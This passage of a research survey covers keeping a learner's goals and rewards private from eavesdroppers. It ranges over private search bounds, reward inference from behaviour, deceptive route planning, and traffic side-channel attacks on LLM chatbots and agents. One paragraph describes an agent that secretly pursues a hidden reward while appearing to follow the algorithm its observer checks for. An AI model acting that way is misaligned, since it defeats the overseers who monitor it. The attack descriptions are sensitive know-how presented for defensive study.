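Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe a compromise called *replicated bisection*, which runs L searches in parallel. With L = 4, the robot does the following:

1. Ask about cells 5, 9 and 13. The responses show that the destination is in the block from 9 to 12.
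2. Ask about the third cell of every block: 3, 7, 11 and 15. Only the response for cell 11 matters, and it is yes.
3. Ask about the fourth cell of every block: 4, 8, 12 and 16. The response for cell 12 is no, so the destination is cell 11.

The eavesdropper sees four identical searches and can't tell which is real. The destination could be either of the last two cells in any block, so the chance of picking the right pair is one in four, or 1/L. The robot needed 11 queries instead of 4.

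These decoys work only while the responses stay secret, because private feedback is the robot's only advantage over someone who sees all its queries. An eavesdropper who overheard the responses in step 1 would know the correct block immediately and could ignore the other three searches. By the end they would know exactly what the robot knows, no matter how many decoys it added.

### Why the cost of privacy differs between formulations

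The number of extra queries the learner needs depends on how privacy is defined. Tsitsiklis and colleagues mainly studied a *worst-case* formulation, in which the queries must leave at least L well-separated answers possible, however unlikely some of them are. In the *Bayesian* formulation, the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, and the eavesdropper's average chance of finding it must be at most 1/L.

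Let w be the width of the interval within which the learner must locate the target, and W the larger width that would satisfy the eavesdropper. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2020) determines the smallest possible number of queries to within 8 in the worst-case formulation and to within about 4L in the Bayesian formulation. All logarithms are to base 2.

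| Requirement | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| No privacy | log(1/w) |
| Worst-case privacy | 2L + log(max(2⁻ᴸ, W)/w) |
| Bayesian privacy | log(1/(LW)) + L log(W/w) |

In the worst-case formulation, privacy adds at most about 2L queries. In the Bayesian formulation, L multiplies part of the search itself.

The worst-case number of queries is low because the learner can create each possible answer with only two. In the strategy from Tsitsiklis and colleagues, the learner tests L tiny intervals of width w, spread over the whole range. If none contains the target, the learner runs an ordinary binary search in the gap that does. If one does, the learner has already finished, but it still runs a fake search in a random gap. An eavesdropper can therefore never rule out that one of the tiny intervals held the answer.

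This protection is weak in practice. With 16 intervals, each about a millionth of the range, the chance that any of them contains the target is about 16 in a million. An eavesdropper who always assumed the later search was real would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge that a practical adversary might ignore such unlikely answers. The Bayesian formulation doesn't allow this trick, so it is a better guide for someone worried about a real eavesdropper.

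Xu (2019), in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning*, proved that the multiplication by L is unavoidable there when W and L are fixed and w is very small. The main argument is short. To narrow the target down from an interval of width W to one of width w, the learner needs about log(W/w) queries inside that interval, because queries elsewhere reveal nothing about where in the interval the target is. The eavesdropper can pick one of the learner's n queries at random and guess the interval it falls in. The guess is right with a probability of at least about

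log(W/w) / n

For this to be no more than 1/L, n must be at least about L log(W/w). The eavesdropper doesn't need to analyse the order of the queries. Xu extends the argument to an eavesdropper who misses some queries at random, and the bound hardly changes if there are enough queries.

For example, suppose that w is 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth of the range, and L is 16. A search without privacy takes 20 queries. The bounds proved by Xu and colleagues put the smallest possible number of queries with privacy in these ranges:

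| Width that satisfies the eavesdropper (W) | Worst-case privacy | Bayesian privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the range | 44 to 48 | 223 to 287 |
| About 1/1,000 | 38 to 42 | 133 to 197 |
| About 1/262,000 | 30 to 36 | 20 to 77 |

Privacy takes far fewer queries when the eavesdropper needs a precise answer. Xu and colleagues explain that the learner can search openly at first, since a rough location is no use to the eavesdropper, and start the decoys only once the remaining interval is about L times W wide. In the 16-cell corridor, the robot could ask about cell 9 openly and then about every cell from 10 to 16, which takes 8 queries instead of 11. The eavesdropper would know that the destination was in the right half, but would have only a one in four chance of picking the right pair of cells.

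### From yes-or-no queries to learning a model

The responses in these searches are simpler than the feedback most learners receive. *Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) considers a learner that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve and receives the exact slope at each point it queries. The increase in queries needed for privacy was again additive in L in a worst-case formulation and multiplicative in a Bayesian one.

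This result requires a large enough variety of possible curves. If the learner knew that the curve was quadratic, it could calculate the minimum from the slopes at any two points. It could choose both points in advance, far from the answer, and the eavesdropper would learn nothing from them. Privacy therefore takes more effort when a learner has to act near the answer to find it.

Privacy is also hard to define correctly. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied noisy slopes and found that privacy multiplies the number of queries by about L, apart from logarithmic factors. Their original definition required every possible eavesdropper to fail on every possible curve. Xu and colleagues pointed out that no learner can satisfy this, because for any curve there is some eavesdropper who ignores the queries and always happens to name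 the right answer. Tang and colleagues then restricted their result to "reasonable" eavesdroppers, who start with no preference between answers and update their beliefs consistently.

A practical case is *federated learning*, in which a server repeatedly sends a model to many users' devices, and each device returns a suggested change. Someone who joins as a user sees every version of the model but not the other users' responses. Xu and colleagues note that the last version alone would give this person a good approximation of the finished model. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (2023) proposes running a fake training process alongside the real one, and uses a Markov decision process to decide when to send queries from each. The eavesdropper in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (2024) also sees the incentive that the learner offers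 for each response, so the fake queries need convincing incentives too.

### Decoys that cost reward

A reinforcement learning agent usually has to act near the answer, because it earns rewards by doing what its owner wants. This suggests that the more demanding, multiplicative case applies. Decoys may also set the agent back more than they would in a search, where a decoy query only takes time. The delivery robot would lose a point for every extra move towards a false destination.

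Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe a related result by Tsitsiklis and Xu about an agent that moves through a network towards a secret goal while an adversary watches its route. The adversary's chance of predicting the goal is inversely proportional to the length of the journey, so halving that chance requires a journey about twice as long. This agent has its goal from the start, as a trained robot would, whereas the learner in a private search is still looking for the answer.

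The closest results for agents that learn from rewards concern *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. A bandit has no changing state, so an action affects only the next reward. In Cohen and Günlü (2025), *Secure Best Arm Identification in the Presence of a Copycat*, a player tries to find the best arm in T attempts while a copycat sees which arms the player chooses but not the rewards. Each arm's expected reward depends on d numbers that describe the arm, such as the features of a product.

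An efficient player gradually eliminates the worse arms. In the last round only two remain, so the copycat can toss a coin and be right almost half the time. The player could avoid this by choosing the arms equally often throughout, but would then learn much more slowly.

Cohen and Günlü propose a third method, in which the player tests combinations of arms. Each suspected arm appears in the combinations as often as many others, and the player uses earlier rewards to work out what each arm contributed. The table compares the methods. Ignoring constants and the difficulty of the problem, the error rate falls exponentially with the quantity in the second column. The last two columns are for d = 1,024.

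| Method | Error falls with | Attempts needed, relative to elimination | Arms the copycat can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | T / log d | 1 | 2 |
| Combined arms | T / (log d)² | About 10 | 512 |
| Equal choice | T / d | About 100 | About 1,000 or more |

Combining arms greatly reduces the reward a player gives up for privacy, but many agents can't do it. A robot can't move left and right at the same time, though a seller can offer a product with mixed features. Cohen and Günlü prove that a player who must use the original arms can't do much better than choosing them all equally often if the best arm is clearly better than the rest. Combining arms also uses no secret key, so a copycat who overheard the rewards could decode them just as the player does.

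Even without the rewards, someone who watches a bandit learner explore can infer something about them. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved that the accuracy of such estimates depends on how much the learner explores. In the form given by Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, the average error for an arm chosen N times is at least

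(1/16) × min(1/√N, 1)

A good learner tries a bad arm only about log T times in T steps. Halving an eavesdropper's minimum error in estimating that arm's reward takes four times as many tries, so a run of 1,000 steps would have to grow to about a trillion steps. A learner that quickly stops choosing bad arms therefore keeps their exact rewards fairly private, although it soon reveals which arm it prefers.

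An agent might also hide one reward behind another. In *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), each arm, or option, gives a public reward and a private one. An observer sees the agent's choices and the public rewards, and checks whether the agent is following an expected learning algorithm. The agent tries to find the arm with the best private reward without looking suspicious. How safely it can choose an arm depends on how close that arm's public reward is to the best one. The paper also describes earlier work by Chang and Bloch on the opposite of the copycat problem. In that work, the adversary sees the rewards but not the actions, and the agent tries to hide that it is choosing arms at all.

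## Can rewards be inferred when the reward signal is hidden?

An owner can encrypt the reward signal, but the agent's behaviour still reflects the rewards it learned from. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. An SA eavesdropper, who records observations and actions but no rewards, has the data for this but also needs some knowledge of the environment dynamics, because whether an action was sensible depends on where the alternatives would have led.

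### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for every move makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any recording. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The corridor robot would always move right if the reward at cell 4 were anything above −10, so an eavesdropper can't tell from its behaviour alone whether reaching that cell is a delivery worth 10 or a crash worth −5.

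A less obvious source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the state that ends the episode, and replace each reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards of a run, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

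In the corridor, suppose Φ is the value of each cell under the optimal policy: 6.2, 8 and 10 for cells 1 to 3, and 0 for cell 4. The new reward for moving right from cell 1 is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right from cell 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Left from cell 1 | −1 | −1.62 |
| Left from cell 2 | −1 | −3.42 |
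| Left from cell 3 | −1 | −3.8 |

The shaped version gives no reward for a delivery and only penalises left moves, each by exactly the amount of future reward that the mistake loses. A robot trained on it would behave just like one trained on the original reward.

An eavesdropper who intercepts the rewards −1, −1, 10 can rule out the shaped rewards, the crash and the zero rewards, and also learns the scale. A value model trains on these numbers, which the eavesdropper can't get from behaviour alone. The eavesdropper still doesn't learn the reward for a left move, because the robot never makes one. If the owner had trained the robot on the shaped rewards, a recording of the finished robot would contain only zeros, but a recording made during training would include the penalties.

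The protection this ambiguity gives the owner depends on what the observer wants to know. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, distinguish a recovered reward function that ranks all policies correctly from one that only has the same optimal policies as the true one. Shaping preserves the full ranking, so an observer who recovers a shaped version can still predict which of any two behaviours the owner would prefer.

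A reward function that gives −1 for each left move and 0 otherwise has the same optimal policy as the owner's real rewards, but it doesn't rank other policies the same way. Under this function, moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 is better than pushing against the left wall forever, because only half of the moves go left. The two are equally bad under the real rewards.

### Do differentially private policies hide the rewards?

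An owner might add noise during training so that the finished policy depends less on the exact rewards. Differential privacy makes this precise. For any two similar reward functions R and R′, and any set S of possible policies, a private learning algorithm M must satisfy

P(M(R) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε_DP) × P(M(R′) ∈ S) + δ

A small privacy budget ε_DP means that the two reward functions lead to nearly the same distribution of policies. The constant δ allows a small probability of failure.

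Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether policies trained with private algorithms hide rewards from inverse reinforcement learning. Their agents crossed a grid of slippery ice to reach a goal, avoiding holes and sometimes passing through high-reward cells. The researchers used 24 maps, half of 5 × 5 cells and half of 10 × 10, and eight private algorithms. One algorithm added noise to each Bellman update, and the other seven were private versions of DQN and PPO. The researchers ran each combination 10 times at nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to infinity (no privacy).

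The attacker knew the environment dynamics and the complete policy, so it had much more information than an eavesdropper. It searched for a reward function that made the policy better than the alternatives by a large margin, preferring rewards that were small in total. Prakash and colleagues then measured how far the reconstructed rewards were from the true ones.

The error didn't depend on the privacy budget ε_DP for any of the eight algorithms. Prakash and colleagues conclude that a private policy does not keep the rewards private. The learning algorithm seemed to matter more than the privacy budget, with rewards hardest to infer from DQN policies and easiest to infer from policies trained with the Bellman-update method.

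However, the error was also similar with no privacy. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that an experimental mistake didn't cause the gap. It could also mean that the attack was too weak to test whether the noise protects the reward function. If an attacker reconstructs even an unprotected reward function badly, adding noise can't make the result much worse, so the error will stay about the same whether or not the noise protects anything.

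Several details support this explanation. Prakash and colleagues used the simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning, which they describe as under-constrained. They also compared the normalised rewards directly, so a shaped reward function would count as a large error even if it ranked every policy correctly. In repeated runs with noise, the variance of the reconstructed reward for each state was only around 10⁻¹⁹. Unless the reconstructed rewards were tiny, either the noise rarely changed the policy or the reconstruction barely changed when it did.

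On some maps the attack's reconstruction clearly showed a row of obstacles or a block of rewarding cells, though on one it marked a dead end as rewarding. Prakash and colleagues don't report how the reconstruction's error compares with that of a randomly chosen reward function, which would have shown how much the attack recovered overall. The experiment is good evidence that these budgets aren't a useful measure of reward privacy, but weaker evidence that the private algorithms failed.

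The guarantee itself may also give little protection. Prakash and colleagues count two reward functions as similar if their difference has an L2 norm of at most 1. Suppose the corridor robot's reward depends only on the cell it enters. Moving its destination from cell 4 to cell 1 changes two rewards by 11 each, so the two reward functions are about 15.6 apart, and getting from one to the other takes 16 steps between similar functions. Ignoring δ, the guarantee allows a policy to be up to exp(16ε_DP) times as likely with one destination as with the other. This factor is about 5 for a budget of 0.1 but almost 9 million for a budget of 1, so the robot could satisfy differential privacy with the larger budget and still make its destination obvious.

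### Why a randomised policy can reveal the ranking

Another defence makes the agent act as randomly as it can while still earning an acceptable reward. If E_min is the lowest expected return the owner will accept, the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises H(π) subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

Here H is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, and E_π[r] is its expected return. Chirra and colleagues proved that this can leak the complete ranking of policies to an observer who uses *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. That method assumes an agent sometimes chooses worse actions, but less often the worse they are, so the observer can infer how strong the agent's preferences are from how often it makes each choice.

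The proof works as follows:

1. The randomised policy is also the one that maximises λE_π[r] + H(π) for some positive number λ. A higher reward target means a larger λ.
2. The observer looks for a reward function r̃ such that the policy maximising E_π[r̃] + H(π) matches the recorded behaviour.
3. The reward functions λr and r̃ therefore lead to the same randomised policy. By an earlier theorem of Skalse and Abate, they must rank all policies in the same order.
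4. Multiplying by λ doesn't change the order, so r̃ ranks policies as r does.

Suppose a robot chooses between three rooms with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Its policy gives each room a probability proportional to exp(λr).

| λ | Room worth 1 | Room worth 2 | Room worth 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 2.85 |
| 0.1 | 30.1% | 33.2% | 36.7% | 2.07 |

The order of the rooms is the same in both rows. The logarithms of the probabilities are also equally spaced, so an observer can infer that the rewards are too. With λ = 0.1, an observer would need about 2,300 visits before the gap between the best two rooms was twice its standard error. Extra randomness therefore slows the observer down, but here the robot loses nearly all the benefit of learning over choosing rooms completely at random, which would earn 2.

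The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable. The observer must know the true long-run frequency of each action in each state, which no finite recording provides, and must correctly model how the agent randomises. The target return must be higher than that of a purely random policy and lower than the best possible return, which would require an infinite λ. A robot that always moves right shows which action is best but not by how much, so a slightly random policy can reveal more about the rewards than a deterministic one.

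Chirra and colleagues also tested observers with only 10 recorded runs. The best policy for the recovered rewards earned almost as much as the true optimal policy, even when the target was very low.

### Pursuing the wrong reward on purpose

Chirra and colleagues proposed an alternative called Max Misinformation. Instead of maximising entropy, the agent maximises an *anti-reward*, r⁻, which is high for behaviour that the optimal policy would avoid:

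maximise E_π[r⁻] subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

One version sets the anti-reward to −log π*(a | s), where π* is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness. For the three rooms, using the λ = 2 policy as π*, the anti-rewards are about 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. If the owner requires an average reward of 2.5, one solution is to visit the best room 75% of the time and the worst room 25% of the time. An observer who assumed that the robot visits better rooms more often would wrongly rank the worst room above the middle one, but would still correctly identify the best room, because the robot has to go there often to meet a high target.

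The table shows the average correlation between the true rewards and those recovered by a maximum-entropy observer given the true action frequencies. A lower correlation means better privacy.

| Environment | Maximum randomness | Max Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated problems | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
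| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Choosing secure network configurations | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Max Misinformation did much better in the first five environments but worse in the last, so Chirra and colleagues' statement that it consistently outperforms randomisation is too strong. The first column also suggests that the practical danger in larger problems is smaller than the theorem implies. Correlation can be low for a shaped reward function that ranks policies correctly, but Chirra and colleagues also used a distance that shaping and scale don't affect. This distance should have been close to 0 if the observer had recovered the ranking, but it was 0.52 in the larger Four Rooms environment and 0.70 in the network environment, about what two unrelated reward functions would give.

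Max Misinformation and a differentially private form of deep Q-learning differed little in privacy. The correlations were 0.30 and 0.31 on random problems, 0.03 and 0.09 in Four Rooms, and 0.05 and 0.11 in Frozen Lake. The main advantage of Max Misinformation is that the owner can choose the minimum reward directly. With the differentially private algorithm, the reward varied widely between runs with the same amount of noise.

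Chirra and colleagues tested an observer who expected deception. This observer grouped the places the agent visited, then inferred rewards from either the most visited group or a random one. Both strategies worked less well than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but neither used knowledge of the deception algorithm. A harder test would use an observer who knew how the agent computed its anti-reward. That observer could search for true rewards that would have produced the recorded behaviour, much as the observer in the theorem does for a randomised policy.

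### Keeping the destination ambiguous during a journey

Some owners only need to hide a destination until the agent is close to it. A van carrying cash is an example. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, assumed that the observer has a list of possible reward functions, such as one for each destination, and compares the agent's moves with the best moves for each. For reward function i, the observer adds up the value lost so far:

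Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s, a′)]

It then gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(Δᵢ), multiplied by how likely the candidate seemed at the start.

In the corridor, suppose the observer thinks the destination is equally likely to be cell 1 or cell 4, and the robot moves right from cell 2. If the destination is cell 4, this is the best move, so Δ is 0. If it is cell 1, moving left would earn 10 immediately, while moving right and coming back is worth only 6.2, so Δ is −3.8. After this single move, the probability of cell 4 is 1/(1 + exp(−3.8)), or about 98%.

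A robot in an open space has more choice. Liu and colleagues' *ambiguity model* considers only actions that make progress towards the real destination, and picks the one that leaves this observer most uncertain. When a false destination becomes implausible, the agent stops trying to make the observer believe in it. Their other method, the *irrationality model*, balances progress against moves that make little sense for any destination.

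The irrationality model deceived a software observer better than the ambiguity model did, but it took longer routes. One measure of deception compares the probability of the most likely false destination with that of the real one, averaged over the journey. A score of 0 means the two looked equally likely. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the stronger irrationality setting −0.01. That setting sometimes produced routes more than four times as long as the honest agent's, while the ambiguity model's routes were much shorter.

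Liu and colleagues then showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people's guesses were close to random. As they saw more of the route, the deceptive agents' destinations were generally harder to guess than the honest agent's, especially with five possible destinations. But with three destinations and three-quarters of the route visible, guesses were better for the ambiguity model than for the honest agent, by less than 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute most of this difference to noise.

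The warning also made people suspicious of honest behaviour. Early in a journey, they often rejected the destination an honest agent was heading for, apparently because they expected a bluff. An observer who expects deception may therefore make new mistakes. However, these participants were paid US$4 for the whole task, so they had little reason to try hard.

The original ambiguity model needs accurate action values for every destination. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that it works badly when agents have to learn these values by trial and error, because each agent explores the direct route to its own destination and learns little about the indirect routes that a deceptive agent will take. Their successor model, DEAM, trains all the agents together while following the deceptive policy, so they gain experience on those indirect routes.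 Its average path cost was 1.1 times the optimum, compared with 1.6 times for the original model trained by trial and error.

Lewis and Miller also tested whether deception helped the agent avoid a pirate who headed for the likeliest destination.

| Agent | Captured by the pirate |
|---|---|
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Older ambiguity model, trained by trial and error | 79.5% |
| Older ambiguity model, with exact values | 57.1% |
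| DEAM | 54.0% |

The benefit was modest because a detour only helps if it sends the pirate the wrong way. In some runs, DEAM made the real destination look less likely than before, but it still looked likelier than any other, so the pirate kept heading there and the agent lost time. In others, the false destination was on the pirate's way to the real one. Lewis and Miller assumed that the observer didn't expect deception.

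An observer can also learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a neural network watch the first 40% to 60% of each journey, guess the destination, then learn from the complete route. Over 400 journeys, the ambiguity model and DEAM gradually lost their effect because the observer learned to recognise patterns in their routes. The paper's own planner kept changing its routes and remained effective for longer, although its journeys were slightly longer. Even so, a pirate guided by the observer caught it more often as the observer improved.

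After each journey, that planner needs the probability the observer gave to every destination. An owner who doesn't know that someone is eavesdropping can't obtain this. The planner also combines the results of two or more journeys to anticipate how the observer will learn. When Cao and colleagues updated the planner from one journey at a time, its performance fell to about the level of an agent that only reacts to the last journey.

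None of these methods can hide a fixed destination from someone who records complete journeys because, as Chirra and colleagues point out, every recording would end there.

### Decoys that cost almost nothing

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, report much cheaper deception. They change how often the agent takes each action in each state, which is the information that inverse reinforcement learning relies on. Their three methods lead the observer to any false conclusion, to one chosen by the owner, or to the belief that a true and a false goal are equally likely. For the first, the agent maximises

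Σ [r(s, a)x(s, a) + β(x(s, a) − x*(s, a))²]

Here x is the discounted frequency of each state and action, x* is the frequency under the best honest policy, and β sets the weight given to deception. Kim and colleagues proved an upper limit on the lost reward that is proportional to β, so an owner can choose β based on how much reward they are willing to lose.

The three methods were tested on a simulated network with five agents, some real and some decoys. The observer tried to identify the real agents by inferring each agent's rewards. All three methods kept at least 98% of the best possible reward.

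This figure depends heavily on the set-up, which included decoys that the corridor robot doesn't have. Each decoy's rewards were only 1% of a real agent's. With one real agent and four decoys, the decoys accounted for less than 4% of the reward available when all five did equally well, so they could behave strangely with almost no loss of reward.

More deception also didn't always mean more privacy. When there was one real agent, an observer using a neural network found it in all 100 runs for β up to 0.3, and in none at 0.4. At 0.9 it succeeded in 42 runs, about twice the number expected from guessing at random among five agents. So an owner would need to test a chosen β rather than assume that a larger one is safer. Kim and colleagues tested three kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, but in all three the observer assumed the behaviour wasn't deceptive.

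### Masking a radar's limits

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies a radar that adapts its signal to a hostile target. The target sends interference, watches how the radar responds, and tries to work out the radar's power budget. This secret differs from the one in the corridor because the target already knows what the radar is trying to maximise, which its own interference helps determine, but doesn't know the power budget that limits the radar's choices.

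The target uses *revealed preference*, a method from economics. If a shopper buys apples when pears would have cost the same, the shopper probably doesn't prefer pears. Enough such choices produce a set of inequalities that any correct explanation of the choices must satisfy. Many explanations will satisfy them, but one that does so by a wide margin looks more convincing than one that barely does.

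The radar therefore chooses responses for which its true budget barely passes. To do this, it deliberately exceeds the budget by the smallest amount that reduces the margin by a chosen fraction η. The radar behaves normally at η = 0, and the margin disappears at η = 1. In a simulation of 100 rounds, stronger masking required larger violations. Masking therefore breaks a resource limit instead of reducing reward, which may be unacceptable if the limit is there for safety.

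*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to the objective. A sensor shifts its responses away from the best ones, by as little as possible, until its true objective only just fits the data. This is closer to reward privacy, but the sensor performs worse on that objective.

Both methods put the true reward at the edge of the set of possible explanations, where an ordinary observer would be unlikely to look. An observer who knew this could start looking there. Pattanayak and colleagues leave adversaries who know about the masking to future work.

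### When both sides expect deception

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build that expectation into the problem. They describe a game in which an attacker on a computer network knows its own goal and a defender doesn't. Whatever one gains the other loses, and both know that the attacker may hide its intentions. If b(θ) is the probability that the attacker has goal θ, then after action a it becomes

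b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ)b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′)b(θ′)

where the sum covers every possible goal θ′. An action is informative only if attackers with different goals would choose it with different probabilities.

Suppose cells 1 and 4 of the corridor are equally likely destinations. If a robot bound for cell 4 starts by moving right 90% of the time, and one bound for cell 1 does so 10% of the time, a right move raises the probability of cell 4 from 50% to 90%. If both robots started by moving right half the time, the move would reveal nothing, but each robot would start in the wrong direction on half of its journeys.

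A fixed trick stops working once the observer includes it in π(a | s, θ), but two goals that produce the same behaviour remain indistinguishable even to an observer who knows the policy. The attacker's best strategy in such a game may still reveal part of its goal if hiding it completely would require giving up too much. Zhang and colleagues compute strategies for both sides, so their defender can prepare for the best possible masking instead of assuming that the attacker is sincere.

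*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to agents' secrets in general. It compares what an observer would see in two worlds that differ only in the secret, and trains the agent to make the two views alike. The comparison has to cover everything the observer can see because, as the paper proves, a training signal based on one channel can give the same score to a policy that reveals nothing and to one that reveals the secret completely through another channel. For example, a delivery robot might take a route that reveals nothing about its destination while sending a request to unlock a particular door.

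Some leakage is also part of the task. If S is the secret, V is everything the observer sees, and C is the part of V that the task forces the agent to show, then

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Stopping at the right door belongs to C, so training can only reduce the last term, which includes what the robot reveals by turning towards the door earlier than it needs to.

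## What protects the signals, and at what cost?

An eavesdropper can train surrogate models only on signals it can read, so encryption is the obvious protection. *Authenticated encryption*, which ordinary HTTPS connections use, adds authentication codes that expose altered messages. Someone between the camera vehicle and its server then could not read the images or perturb them unnoticed, but could still delay or block them.

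Encryption and authentication protect messages only while they travel between the robot and the server. They don't stop an attacker who has broken into either one, where the messages are readable. They also don't hide the robot's movements in public, so anyone with a camera in the corridor could record it passing through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. And if someone holds a misleading picture in front of the robot's camera, the robot will encrypt and authenticate the false image like any other.

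Encryption cannot hide an agent's actions from the website it is using, because the website has to receive them. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested whether a website can tell which language model is controlling a visitor's browser, using only the visitor's actions and their timing. Its classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 70% for most models. A random guess among 14 models would be right about 7% of the time.

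### What packet sizes and timing reveal

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that modern encryption hides a message's content but not its length, to which it adds only a small constant. If a server sent the corridor robot its commands as text, an eavesdropper could tell "right" from "left" because it is one letter longer. The eavesdropper could not tell the rewards "-1" and "10" apart by length, because both have two characters.

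Chatbots leak information this way because they send a reply as they write it, often one token at a time. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes, then guessed the text from the sequence of lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether sizes and timing also reveal the topic of a question. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each repeated 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering traffic, holding back 20 versions for testing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where 100% is perfect and random guessing gets about 50%.

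The target topic would be rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could find at least a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms. This estimate is fragile because, according to their figures, a single false alarm in the test would reduce the share of correct alerts from 100% to 2.3% for an attacker who finds a tenth of the targets. These figures imply a test with only about 2,350 unrelated conversations, too few to rule out false alarms among 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection.

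Agents that use tools have more distinctive traffic than chatbots, because a web search, a program run and an image download each produce a different pattern of bursts and pauses. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on these patterns. It was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents a user was talking to. The researchers then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational category, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

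In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. Their classifier identified the task about 86% of the time, and 66.5% to 78% of the time from one agent's traffic alone. Without any information related to message size, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, so making all messages the same length would not hide the task.

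These figures probably overstate what an eavesdropper could do on a real network. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, and the attacker had labelled examples of every task it might encounter. When the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data, the attacker's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

All these attacks recover topics, activities or approximate text, not rewards. If a training service sends the score after each attempt in an encrypted message of fixed length, an eavesdropper can see when the attempt ended but can't read the score. The attacks also don't recover the camera images and exact actions needed to train an imitation model for a robot. Encryption therefore prevents most of the snooping attacks on Atari agents, even though encrypted traffic still leaks other kinds of information.

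### Hiding sizes and timing

The strongest defense is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when there is no data to send. This uses a lot of bandwidth and adds delay, so McDonald and Bar Or tested three methods with less overhead. The table gives the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
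|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These reductions may matter in practice, even though they look small. In the main experiment, for a model with a score of 93.4%, only 2.3% of an attacker's alerts were correct when the attacker found a tenth of the rare targets. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most other models.

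Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for other companies, began adding random padding after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or told providers about theirs in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October. Other providers declined or did not reply. Microsoft says in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, that random padding on its Azure service reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. OpenAI's padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth, according to its developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

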